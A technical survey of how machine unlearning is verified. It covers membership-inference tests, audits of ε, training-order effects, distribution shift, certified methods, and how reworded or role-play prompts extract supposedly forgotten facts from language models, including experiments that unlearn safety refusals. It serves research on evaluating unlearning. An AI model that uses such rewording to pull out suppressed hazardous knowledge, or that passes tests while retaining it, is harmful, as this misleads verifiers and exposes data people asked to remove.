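The definition by Sarmasarkar and colleagues requires only that some reference procedure exists that uses the retain set alone, and this need not be the provider's ordinary training procedure. This is enough for someone who wants their data gone, since little can be learned about their data from a model that could just as well have come from a procedure that never used it. But a verifier cannot check the certificate by training a few models in the ordinary way and comparing, because an honestly certified model may differ from all of them.

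### Estimating ε from many models

Most unlearning methods have no certificate, so researchers estimate ε by experiment. The 2023 competition with the age-guessing model was an early attempt to do this on a large scale. It was part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and ran on the data-science platform Kaggle from September to November, with 1,338 participants from 72 countries. The organisers rejected any method that took more than about 20% of the retraining time.

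To estimate ε for a forgotten face, the organisers recorded the probability that each unlearned model and each retrained model gave to the correct answer. They rescaled the probabilities to make the distributions more bell-shaped, then looked for the rule that best distinguished the unlearned models' values from the retrained models' values. Some rules used one cut-off. Others used two and assigned everything between them to the group with the sharper peak, because some unlearning methods gave results bunched in a narrow peak that a single cut-off could not separate.

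Each rule has two error rates, and turning the inequalities above around gives an estimate of ε:

ε̂ = max{ ln( (1 − δ − a)/b ), ln( (1 − δ − b)/a ) }

If a rule wrongly flags 5% of retrained models and misses half of the unlearned ones, the estimate is ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. The organisers kept the largest estimate for each face, since unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack and not the average one. They combined the estimates for all the faces into a measure of forgetting quality, F, and multiplied it by two ratios:

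score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained)

A method that forgot well but damaged the model lost points. The organisers assessed each face separately because two methods with the same overall ε could treat individual faces very differently. They compared the models' outputs because comparing millions of parameters directly would have taken too much computation.

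Triantafillou and colleagues report that the best entries beat the existing methods on this measure. However, with sets of 512 models, the smallest nonzero error rate the organisers can observe is 1/512, which limits the estimated ε to about 6.2. The method can therefore rank moderately good algorithms, but it cannot measure how bad a very bad one is.

The repeated-run audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues needs no retrained models. Each run trains on the retain set and a random half of the candidate batches, then unlearns that half, and the auditor guesses which half it was. If unlearning works, the final model should look like one trained on the retain set alone, whichever half was chosen.

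To turn correct guesses into a bound, the researchers use a triangle argument. If every final model is within ε of the same reference, any two of them are within 2ε of each other. With six batches there are 20 ways to choose three, so blind guessing finds the right three 5% of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the best possible auditor succeeds at most

e² / (e² + 19)

of the time, or 28%. An auditor who succeeds reliably more often has refuted the claim that ε is 1. In the actual audit the researchers count correct guesses over many independent runs, let the auditor abstain on doubtful batches, and report the largest ε that they can rule out with 95% confidence.

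The audit assumes the auditor knows the model's starting weights and the order in which training shuffled the data, but not the other random choices, such as added noise. The auditor first needs about 50 calibration runs of the whole procedure to learn what a model looks like with and without each batch.

Among the methods without a valid certificate, the bounds varied widely. One method adjusts the parameters using an estimate of the curvature of the training error. It has a proven guarantee for convex problems, but a provider would use it on neural networks, which are not convex. On a neural network, with a random sample as the forget set, the audit gave this method a lower bound of 142.5, the highest of any method. Simply training further on the retain set gave 81.5. Gradient ascent followed by such training gave 79.5 on the same pictures but only 0.17 on a small language model trained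 on Shakespeare's plays, so a low bound in one setting is weak evidence of a low bound in another.

The bounds for the two certified methods stayed far below the nominal guarantees even when the researchers set the target ε very high. For one method, the bound stayed at about 0 even when ε was 100,000, a value that guarantees nothing. Either that method forgets much better than its proof requires or the audit misses what remains.

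The audit's settings explain part of the contrast. For the certified methods, the researchers used six large batches and 100 runs. By their formula, even an auditor who guessed every batch correctly in all 100 runs could show only that ε is greater than about 3.2. For the uncertified methods on pictures, they used 4,500 batches of one picture each, which allows far higher bounds. They explain that certified methods limit the influence of each batch so tightly that the auditor needs large batches to detect anything. The limit of 3.2 does not explain the bounds of zero, though, because the audit could have produced a bound of 1 or 2 and did not.

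Tests on two simple convex problems show how much the audit can miss, even in easy cases. In one, the guarantee was ε = 10, but a version of the audit that looks directly at the weights gave a lower bound of about 2.5. In the other, the guarantee was ε = 100 and the lower bound was about 2.3.

The main audit covers only δ = 0, because the triangle argument becomes too loose otherwise, while the certificates it examines allow a small positive δ. A high bound is strong evidence against a method, but strictly speaking it refutes only the δ = 0 version of the claim, which allows no exceptions.

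### The same data in a different order

The order of training stages, like the random seed, makes "the retrained model" ambiguous. Developers usually train language models in stages, starting with general text, then instructions, then safety behaviour or specialist knowledge. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Jiatong Yu and three colleagues at Princeton examine what happens when two models go through the same stages in a different order and then the same unlearning procedure.

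They prove a theorem for a simple case, linear regression with more parameters than data points. Each stage fits its own dataset while a penalty keeps the parameters close to where the previous stage left them:

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Two models start from zero. One trains on dataset A and then B, and the other on B and then A. They end up with different parameters because many parameter settings fit the data and each order leads to a different one. Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent.

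The proof follows the difference between the two sets of parameters, Δ. When one subtracts one model's update from the other's, the forget set's labels cancel, and what remains is

Δ_t = (I + M) Δ_{t−1}, with M = (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ X_U

Here X_U holds the k forgotten examples, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ unchanged. M stretches Δ in the directions that the forgotten examples span and does nothing in the others. So any initial difference in those directions grows by some percentage at every step, like compound interest. After enough steps, the squared gap between the models' predictions on test data is at least

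(σ² · ‖P_U Δ₀‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where P_U Δ₀ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the stretched directions, ρ is its growth rate, m is the number of test points and σ measures how strongly the test data respond to those directions.

Suppose two models' predictions start 0.01 apart and the gap grows by 10% per step. The gap is about 0.026 after 10 steps, 0.11 after 25 and 1.2 after 50. If a model must be within 0.1 of the retrained model to count as behaving like it, both models could meet that tolerance at step 10, but at most one could at step 50, whatever the retrained model predicts.

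The theorem's assumptions are mild for linear regression. The data must come from continuous distributions, so that the two orders don't lead to the same model by coincidence. The forgotten examples must not be redundant, and there must be at least as many test points as forgotten examples. The theorem covers gradient ascent on a squared error and guarantees the growth only from a certain step on.

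The theorem compares the unlearned models with one common target. Even if each model were instead compared with one retrained in its own order without the forget set, at least one would eventually miss its target, because the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing while the gap between the targets is fixed. A more serious weakness is that gradient ascent on a squared error eventually drives any single model arbitrarily far from any target, so the result after many steps is unsurprising. Developers stop long before then, and the theorem does not settle the more important question of whether order matters in the first few steps.

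Yu and colleagues examined this with five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model further on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented biographies, school maths problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order, which gave 20 models. They then made each model unlearn the refusals for one pass through the data, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO. They chose refusals as the forget set to represent a realistic training stage, and did not release the resulting models.

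The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The score is how much the average log probability of refusals, including 20 rephrasings, fell, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
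| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

For the smallest Llama model, a score of 7.89 means that refusals became about 2,700 times less likely, and 0.18 means that they became about a sixth less likely. The same unlearning procedure, applied to models trained on the same data, nearly eliminated refusals in one case and barely reduced them in the other. In the largest Qwen model, refusals became more likely when they had come last in training. Unlearning used half the learning rate for the 13B and 14B models, so their scores are not comparable with those of the smaller models.

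Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the refusals last, a pattern the researchers call the recency effect. The published scores include two exceptions among the 15 combinations of model and method, both with SimNPO, though the paper mentions only one.

The damage to other abilities also depended on the order. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on the maths problems differed by 24 percentage points between the best and worst order for Llama 13B, and by 28 points for Qwen 14B. Differences before unlearning do not explain all of this variation, because for two of the Llama models the researchers found pairs of versions that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and diverged during it.

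In a smaller experiment, training order also affected whether forgetting one wording of an answer extended to another. Researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the two wordings. That wording became unlikely in every order, but the other became unlikely only in the two orders that began with the wording to be unlearned.

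These experiments show that order matters early, but not how far any model ended up from a retrained one, because the researchers did not retrain any models for comparison. They also did not measure a noise floor. Training a 14-billion-parameter model through all four stages took about a day on four high-end processors, so they repeated only a few experiments, with the smallest models. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, though the gap between 7.89 and 0.18 probably isn't.

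The result applies only to what the paper calls local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. It does not cover certified methods, methods that also train on retained data, or methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training, such as by splitting the data into shards. This excludes much of what is done in practice, since developers often add retained data to limit the damage. The authors conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it ignores the model's training history, it uses only the forget set, and it matches a retrained model. The provider usually knows the training history and could take it into account. An outside verifier usually does not know it and so cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the method, the history or the provider's lack of effort.

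### Comparing with the original model as well

If some difference from a retrained model is unavoidable, a test that looks for any difference will eventually fail every unlearning method. Ribero and colleagues prove that their own test, given enough samples, detects any fixed difference between two distributions with near certainty. Statisticians normally want this property, but in unlearning it means that a successful method fails if it leaves a harmless trace, and that more data makes this wrong result more likely.

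They propose a relative test instead, which asks whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original model, which was trained on the forget set. Random differences and small side effects of unlearning matter much less in this test. The verifier still needs retrained models and now also needs the original, so verification takes no less work.

A relative test can also be too lenient, because a model can be closer to the retrained model than to the original while being far from both. Dine and Furon applied a simple version to each forgotten airplane picture, which passed if the unlearned model's answer was closer to the retrained model's than to the original's. SCRUB, a method that pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set while preserving them elsewhere, produced a model with a divergence of 29 from the retrained model, compared with 5.0 for the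 untouched original. Yet 48% of the pictures passed. The test also ranked the methods differently than divergence did. The closest model passed on 59% of the pictures, and another that was twice as far away passed on 73%. A verifier therefore also needs a limit on absolute distance that takes the noise floor into account.

### Stored statistics that nobody records

Two models can also differ because of numbers that neither training nor unlearning sets directly. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network to keep them in a steady range. During training, each layer keeps a running average of the mean and variance of its signals, and the finished model uses these stored values to classify pictures. The averages change as data pass through the network, rather than through the training algorithm's parameter updates.

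A retrained model accumulates its stored values only from retained data. Depending on the procedure, an unlearned model may keep the original model's values or an average that built up while the parameters were still changing. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, found no release of unlearned models that recorded how these values arose. Of the 19 papers they examined that compared such networks with a retrained model, only four mentioned the issue.

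An audit published in September 2026 examined 263 saved models, or checkpoints, from two public collections of unlearned image classifiers. The auditors first confirmed that each checkpoint reproduced its published scores. They then froze the parameters, recomputed only the stored values from a sample of retained pictures, and measured the scores again. For 221 checkpoints they did this ten times with freshly drawn samples, and counted a score as moved only if it rose by more than 1.2 percentage points every time. That margin is the typical spread between seeds in the larger collection. A checkpoint whose true shift was exactly at the margin would meet this criterion by chance about once in a thousand cases.

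Accuracy on the forget set shifted for 47 of the 221 checkpoints, typically by about 2.2 points. Retain-set accuracy shifted for 39 checkpoints and test-set accuracy for 40. These shifts depended more on the individual checkpoint than on the method. For one method, the average shift was statistically equivalent to zero, but 8 of its 45 checkpoints still shifted. A verifier therefore cannot use a method's published average to determine how stable a particular model's score is.

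Recalculation also changed some verdicts. In one collection, a model passes if its accuracies on the forget set and the test set differ by at most 5 points. A model that had unlearned 2% of its data with the Bad Teacher method had a gap of 4.1 points as released and 5.7 points after recalculation, so it went from pass to fail. Twelve verdicts changed in this way. Only four of these changes were larger than the shift of about 0.7 points that recalculation causes even when no data has been removed, and only two held up in all ten repetitions. Shen and Li present this as proof that the choice can matter, not as an estimate of how often it does, and they regard the recalculated score as one of several reasonable conventions.

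The researchers tested whether the stored values still carried traces of the removed data, so that recalculating them exposed a failure to forget. On 20 checkpoints, they recalculated the values from sets of pictures of equal size, replacing retained pictures with removed ones in some sets. Including removed pictures changed accuracy on the forget set by 0.015 points on average, and by 0.057 points when the sets included all the removed pictures. Both changes are much smaller than the 1.2-point margin.

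Shifts tended to be large when the stored values were outdated, meaning far from the values recalculated for the final parameters. Unlearning changes the parameters, and if the stored values aren't updated to match, they no longer fit the network. A higher score after recalculation can therefore mean that the network works better, not that it remembers the forgotten pictures. In the collection of models that had to forget a whole class, accuracy on that class stayed at zero wherever recalculation improved the other scores.

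Shen and Li also discuss a paper published the same month by Kalani and colleagues, who trained their own models and found that recalculation changed accuracy on the forget set by up to 78 points. In the public collections, Shen and Li saw similarly large recoveries only in models that had already failed their collection's own criterion.

The problem does not affect most language models, because they use other kinds of normalisation, which calculate the mean or scale from each input and store no running averages. Shen and Li looked for a similar effect in the stored scaling factors that developers calculate when they compress a model to run at lower precision. Recalculating those factors did not produce the effect in any of the 118 image models they tested, 47 of which used the transformer design common in language models. They did not test any language models.

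## When the forgotten and comparison data come from different distributions

Most tests of unlearning need suitable data for comparison as well as a suitable model. A membership inference test compares a model's responses to the forget set with its responses to unseen examples, which is valid only if the two sets are otherwise alike. If they also differ in topic, date or source, that difference also affects the result. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and it can cause false fails and false passes even if the verifier does everything else correctly.

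### How a membership test works

The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer or to the words that come next in a text. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on an example suggests that the model was trained on it. The verifier picks a loss threshold and classifies examples below it as members of the training set and the rest as non-members.

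The result depends on the threshold, so researchers usually report the AUC, which summarises all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. After successful unlearning, the forget set should look like unseen data, so the AUC should be about 0.5.

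*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains when this reasoning holds. If both sets are random draws from the same distribution and the model has no information about the members, no test can be right more than half the time in the long run, so any better result must come from the model. If the sets differ in kind, a test can be right every time without using the model. For example, if every training document began with the same phrase and no other document did, checking for that phrase would separate the sets.

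Ordinary differences in topic have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a publisher asks a provider to remove its football reports, and the verifier compares them with unseen articles about tax law. The provider has honestly retrained, so the model has seen neither set. Its average loss is 2.0 on the football reports and 2.5 on the tax articles, simply because football reports are more predictable. Within each set, the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two randomly chosen losses, one from each set, then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. So

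AUC = Φ(0.5 / 0.71) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. With a threshold of 2.25, the verifier would classify 69% of the articles "correctly". Even with a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of the tax articles, the verifier would flag 9% of the football reports. Testing more articles would only make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer.

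### What happened with language models

Much of the early evidence that membership tests work on language models had this flaw. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers chose documents that a model had probably trained on and compared them with documents written after its training ended.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the effect on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text, the Pile, is public and has an official test set. They tried five membership tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. When the non-members came from the official test set, no AUC exceeded 0.6 except on GitHub code. When they replaced the non-member Wikipedia articles with ones written at least three years later than the members, the best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Newer articles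 use newer terms and share fewer phrases with the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences appeared in the Pile, compared with more than 30% for non-member articles from the same period as the members.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tried to identify training data without using the model. On eight published evaluation datasets, simple classifiers that used only the text or image captions outperformed the best reported membership tests. WikiMIA, one of these datasets, contains Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written after 1 January 2023 as non-members. When 5% of non-members were wrongly flagged, the best membership test found 43.2% of the members, a check for dates after 2022 found 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words appeared found 94.7%.

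Even careful matching left differences between the two sets. In one dataset of old books, both sets contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied them, had changed the standard text at the front of its files, and some links that had ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Using such details, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of the members at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 18.8% for the best membership test. They concluded that nobody could rely on the existing tests to audit unlearning. A review from the same year, *SoK* (2024), found strong shifts in all six of the after-the-fact datasets it examined. These results discredit the evaluations, but they do not prove that the tests detect nothing.

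Newer benchmarks control for this problem. Because developers shuffle the training data, Wang and colleagues can take a model saved partway through training and treat the text it has already processed as members and the text still to come as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, close to chance, so the two sets appear to be alike. Six published membership tests then had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance. With a standard error of about 0.013, the experiment could still have missed a weak effect, such as an AUC of 0.52.

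The same paper explains how cleaning the data can create a shift. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in a collection. If both copies end up in the training set, removing duplicates leaves one of them. If both end up in the test set, both remain, because the developer checks the test set only against the training set. The two sets then have different mixes of documents, and in one case a classifier that never queried the model told them apart with an AUC of 0.86. Removing duplicates before splitting the data avoids this, but it has to be done before training.

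*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly more favourable results. The researchers used OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, and matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on text quality and date. A word-based classifier with no access to the model scored an AUC of 0.50, while the best of 18 membership tests reached 0.68. One of the two best tests compares the model's loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. It averaged 0.59 on data from the main training stage and 0.78 on data from the next stage. The researchers attribute the higher score to the curated maths problems in that stage. When they deliberately mismatched the two sets, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, which is most of the 0.50 between chance and perfect separation.

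The 0.68 may partly reflect a distribution shift. Shi and colleagues kept only non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-token sequences with the training data (a token is a word or part of a word). Duan and colleagues had shown that a similar filter makes non-members artificially easy to recognise. On medical papers, it raised the best AUC from 0.559 to 0.792. Matching the word frequencies probably reduces this effect but may not remove it.

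The problem also affects audio. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 for a membership inference test on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. Acoustic features alone reached 0.998 without access to the model. The test also separated training data from two different collections almost perfectly, although membership could not explain the difference because both sets were training data.

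### A weak test passes everyone

Even before unlearning, a fair membership test often detects little of the data from the main training stage. The verifier therefore has to check first that the test can detect the data in the original model.

Pooling examples gives the verifier more power. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that it is much easier to tell whether a model trained on a whole dataset than whether it trained on one item. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations in the average score. A shift that small is nearly useless for judging a single document, but with 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 comparison documents, it is about four standard errors. But a difference in topic that shifts the average by the same amount would look equally convincing, so pooling makes it even more important that the two sets match.

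### One test for all examples or one for each

Examples within a set also differ in difficulty, which probably explains why one test wrongly flagged the same CIFAR-100 pictures on all ten seeds. Suppose a model that saw neither of two pictures gives the right label a probability of 95% for the easy one and 10% for the hard one. Another model, which was trained on the hard picture and then unlearned it badly, gives that picture's right label 50%. Any single threshold low enough to catch this failure would also wrongly flag the easy picture.

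Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore fitted a separate test to each example. The verifier trains many stand-in models and, for each example, compares models that learned and then unlearned it with models that never saw it. The test rescales the probability p of the right answer to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), fits a bell curve N to each group's values, and calculates

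P(unlearned) = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁) / [N(φ; μ₁, σ₁) + N(φ; μ₀, σ₀)]

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models that unlearned the example, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for models that never saw it. For the hard picture, 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −2.2. If both standard deviations are 1 and unlearned models average 0, a value of 0 gives a 92% probability that the model had trained on the picture.

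In the main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method 40 times on each classifier. Each run removed 200 pictures from a single class, and the unseen pictures used for comparison came from the same class. Before unlearning, both kinds of test identified members with over 78% accuracy. After the best unlearning methods, the common test's accuracy fell below 55%, which earlier researchers would have counted as near success. The fitted test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the common test scored 54%, the fitted test would score 58% to 62%.

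These classifiers averaged only 73% accuracy on new pictures, partly because the researchers trained them on half the data. The classifiers may therefore have memorised more than better-trained models would. Both tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the one that needs less computation can still help researchers choose between methods.

The gap was wider for a language model. The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2 further on about 1,000 general examples and 300 invented ones, which included random strings, private facts about made-up people and false answers. They then tried to unlearn each kind of invented example. The fitted test's accuracy stayed above 80% except on the random strings. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but with more passes their loss rose so far above normal that they became easy to identify again. Unlearning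 too much also leaves a trace, so an AUC far below 0.5 is no better than one far above it.

Unlearning also exposed other people's data, which a check of the forget set alone would miss. One method trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set at the same time. After unlearning with this method, the fitted test did better than before on nearly 70% of the retained pictures.

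Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that even fitted tests give results that are too favourable when the forget set is a random sample, because models barely memorise most examples. They instead mixed pictures that models memorise strongly with pictures that models hardly memorise. For SCRUB, the AUC was 0.52 on random pictures and 0.74 on the memorised ones in the mixture. A provider could therefore pass a test on randomly chosen records while failing to protect the people with the most unusual data, who probably have the most to lose.

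They also separate two questions that earlier tests had merged. The first is whether someone who can query only the unlearned model can tell that an example was once in the training data. The second is whether the model treats the example as a retrained model would. Unlearning changes a model's responses even to examples it never saw, so the questions need different baselines. For a method that removes small weights and then trains on the retain set, the test for the first question was 54.4% accurate and the test for the second 81.1%, so the method appears to protect privacy well but match a retrained model poorly.

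A fitted test also reduces the problem of mismatched sets, because it compares an example with itself across models rather than with other examples. But it requires training those models on data like the provider's. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 examples with their method takes about 36 times as much computation as training one stand-in model, and that the method of Hayes and colleagues takes about 270 times as much. Even then, stronger tests may find little in large training sets. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used up to 256 stand-in models and never reached an AUC of 0.7 on a language model with 140 million parameters.

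### When a whole group asks for deletion

Researchers usually choose the forget set at random, but real requests come in clusters. A new privacy law may prompt people in one region to ask for deletion, or a news story may lead parents of young children to do the same.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 records belong to people over 65. If 8,000 random people ask for deletion, that group still makes up about 10% of the retain set. If all 8,000 are over 65, the group's share falls to 2,000 of 92,000, or 2.2%. A model retrained on this data will probably be less accurate for older people, and it will differ from the original far more than a model retrained after random deletions would. A verifier who expects the unlearned model to be as accurate as the original would fail an honest provider.

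Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, examine what this does to certificates. Many certified methods take a single Newton step, a jump from the original parameters w* toward the estimated minimum of the loss on the retain set:

w̃ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_R(w*)

The gradient ∇L_R gives the slope of the retain-set loss, and the matrix H gives its curvature. The term λI keeps the calculation stable. The provider then adds random noise to every parameter to hide the remaining error. For given values of ε and δ, which limit how distinguishable the unlearned and retrained models may be, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least

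σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is an upper bound on the distance between w̃ and the retrained model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ.

The jump relies on the curvature staying the same along the way. If the original and retrained models are a distance d apart, the slope that remains after the jump can be as large as (M/2) · d², where M is an upper limit on how fast the curvature changes. A biased deletion that triples d therefore makes this bound on the slope nine times as large. The provider must then add much more noise, which damages the model, or accept a larger ε, which weakens the guarantee. If the provider keeps using a Δ that is valid only for random deletions, the certificate is wrong, and a verifier who accepts it risks a false pass.

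The method that Guo and Cao propose replaces the jump with several shorter steps, each inside a "trust region" where the estimate of the loss is reliable. After each step, it compares the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall. If the ratio is below 0.1, it rejects the step and halves the region. If the ratio is at least 0.9, it doubles the region. The bound on the distance to the target shrinks with the number of accepted steps T, in proportion to

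(1 − 0.1 · κ · τ · μ/L)^(T/2)

Here μ and L are the smallest and largest curvatures along the path, κ measures how accurately the method solves each step, and τ limits the step size.

Even in the best case, where κ, τ and μ/L are all 1, the theory guarantees only that the ten steps used on CIFAR-10 would shrink the bound to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its starting value. The bound also assumes that the loss curves upward everywhere along the path, which in a neural network requires heavy damping. The method then targets the minimum of the damped loss, which ordinary retraining would not necessarily reach. Finally, the method estimates L from a few calculations rather than proving a limit on it.

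The experiments concentrated deletions in selected classes, causing a shift of 0.104 in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Deleting four fifths of the pictures in two of CIFAR-10's ten classes would cause a shift of about 0.10, while random deletions of up to 10,000 examples caused shifts of less than 0.00002. The table compares the new method with an earlier one-step method for neural networks. The accuracy gap is how many points the unlearned model falls below a retrained one.

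| Dataset | Accuracy gap, one step | Accuracy gap, trust region | Time, one step | Time, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4.2 | 1.4 | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.2 | 4.1 | 105 s | 355 s |

The new method reduces the gap by about two thirds. It takes more than three times as long but is still faster than retraining. Part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the baseline, because the retrained model for the new method was 1.6 points less accurate. The paper's list of settings does not include ε or δ, so it is unclear how much protection these models had.

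Guo and Cao also changed the measurements. They compare the unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's instead of the original model's. For the membership test, they compare the forget set with unseen data and report the retrained model's score next to the unlearned model's. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models scored about 56%, the one-step method 53.3% and the new method 54.4%. The paper labels these figures accuracy in one place and AUC in another. A verifier who took 50% as the ideal would rank the one-step method first and honest retraining last, but the new method is closer than the one-step method to the retrained models' score.

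Deleting a whole class is an extreme case. Naderloui and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it violates the assumptions of membership tests. If all the forgotten pictures show cats and none of the comparison pictures do, anyone can tell the two sets apart without using the model.

### Which mismatches cause false passes

The direction of the error depends on which set is harder for the model. Suppose a model that never saw the forget set has an average loss of 2.5 on it, and training on the set lowers this to 2.25. The standard deviation is again 0.5, and the verifier rejects any model with an AUC of 0.6 or more.

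| Comparison data | Average loss | AUC if the provider removed the data | AUC if the provider kept it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty as the forget set | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | None |
| Harder than the forget set | 2.75 | 0.64 | 0.76 | False fail |
| Easier than the forget set | 2.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | False pass |

Comparison data tend to be harder for the model than the forget set when they are newer, or when someone has filtered out everything that resembles the training data. Both lead to false fails. Comparison data tend to be easier when they contain near-copies of training documents, or when the forget set is unusual, such as minority-language text that the verifier compares with ordinary web pages. A provider can then pass without having removed anything.

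Group deletions can cause either error. If a whole region is removed from the training data and the verifier compares its records with unseen records from everywhere, the forget set will usually be harder for the model, so a false pass is the likely error. A verifier who also rejects unusually low AUCs would instead fail an honest provider. Comparing the region's records with unseen records from the same region would avoid both problems.

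When no well-matched data exist, the verifier can compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. In all three rows of the table, the AUC is 0.12 to 0.14 higher if the provider kept the data than if it removed them, so subtracting the retrained model's AUC from the unlearned model's largely cancels the mismatch. Setting aside a random share of every group's records before training, as Das and colleagues recommend for data in general, takes less computation than retraining. However, the provider has to do this before anyone asks for deletion, and the verifier has to trust that those records stayed out of training.

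## When later questions differ from the test questions

The questions in a test are also a sample. A verifier asks a few dozen or a few thousand, and users then ask millions more, many in forms the verifier never tried. If the model cannot answer the test questions but can answer the later ones, the test gives a false pass, however well the verifier chose the comparison data.

A model can pass the test questions and still reveal information about the forget set under later ones if the unlearning method suppresses that information instead of removing it. After removal, the weights hold no more information about the forget set than a retrained model's weights do, so neither questions nor inspection can bring out more. Suppression leaves the information in the weights and only stops the model from giving it when asked in the tested form. Some methods suppress by design, because they add text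 or learned signals to each prompt and leave the weights alone. Other methods change the weights, and a verifier who sees only the answers to the test questions can't tell whether such a method removed the information or suppressed it.

Suppose later questions come in several forms, such as plain questions, role-play and unfinished sentences. If a share w_j of them has form j, and that form brings out the information at a rate r_j, the overall leak rate is

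L = Σ_j w_j · r_j

A verifier who asks 40 plain questions and sees no leaks can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate for plain questions is below 7.2%. The test did not measure the leak rate for other forms of question. If 5% of later questions have a form that leaks 80% of the time, the overall rate is at least 4%, but someone who uses only that form gets the information 80% of the time. The largest leak rate r_j therefore matters more than the average for hazardous knowledge, which people may seek on purpose.

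Unlearning methods can fit the wording of the test questions closely. TOFU, the benchmark of invented author biographies, uses the same questions to define the forget set and to test forgetting. Methods such as NPO lower the probability of specific answers to specific questions, and their objective does not cover other wordings. In the Princeton experiment on training order, whether the effect spread to another wording depended on the order in which the model had learned its data. Researchers fit the method to the test again when they pick the settings with the best benchmark score.

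### Fictional authors under pressure

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft measured how much leakage depends on the question asked. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all of TOFU, a set of 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. They then applied six unlearning methods to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

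SPUL and ICUL leave the model's weights unchanged. SPUL adds learned signals to the prompt, and ICUL adds examples with wrong answers. The other four methods change the weights. NPO and SimNPO make the model less likely to give the answers it is meant to forget, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the material to be forgotten.

The benchmark's main score, Forget Quality, is a p-value. For each question, the benchmark compares the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then checks whether these comparisons look like those from a model trained without the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means the test found no difference.

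For the leakage test, the researchers took the 40 questions about two forgotten authors and put each one in eight forms. A second language model wrote the questions and reworded them when they failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | Forget Quality, 20 authors | Leak rate under pressure, 2 authors |
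|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
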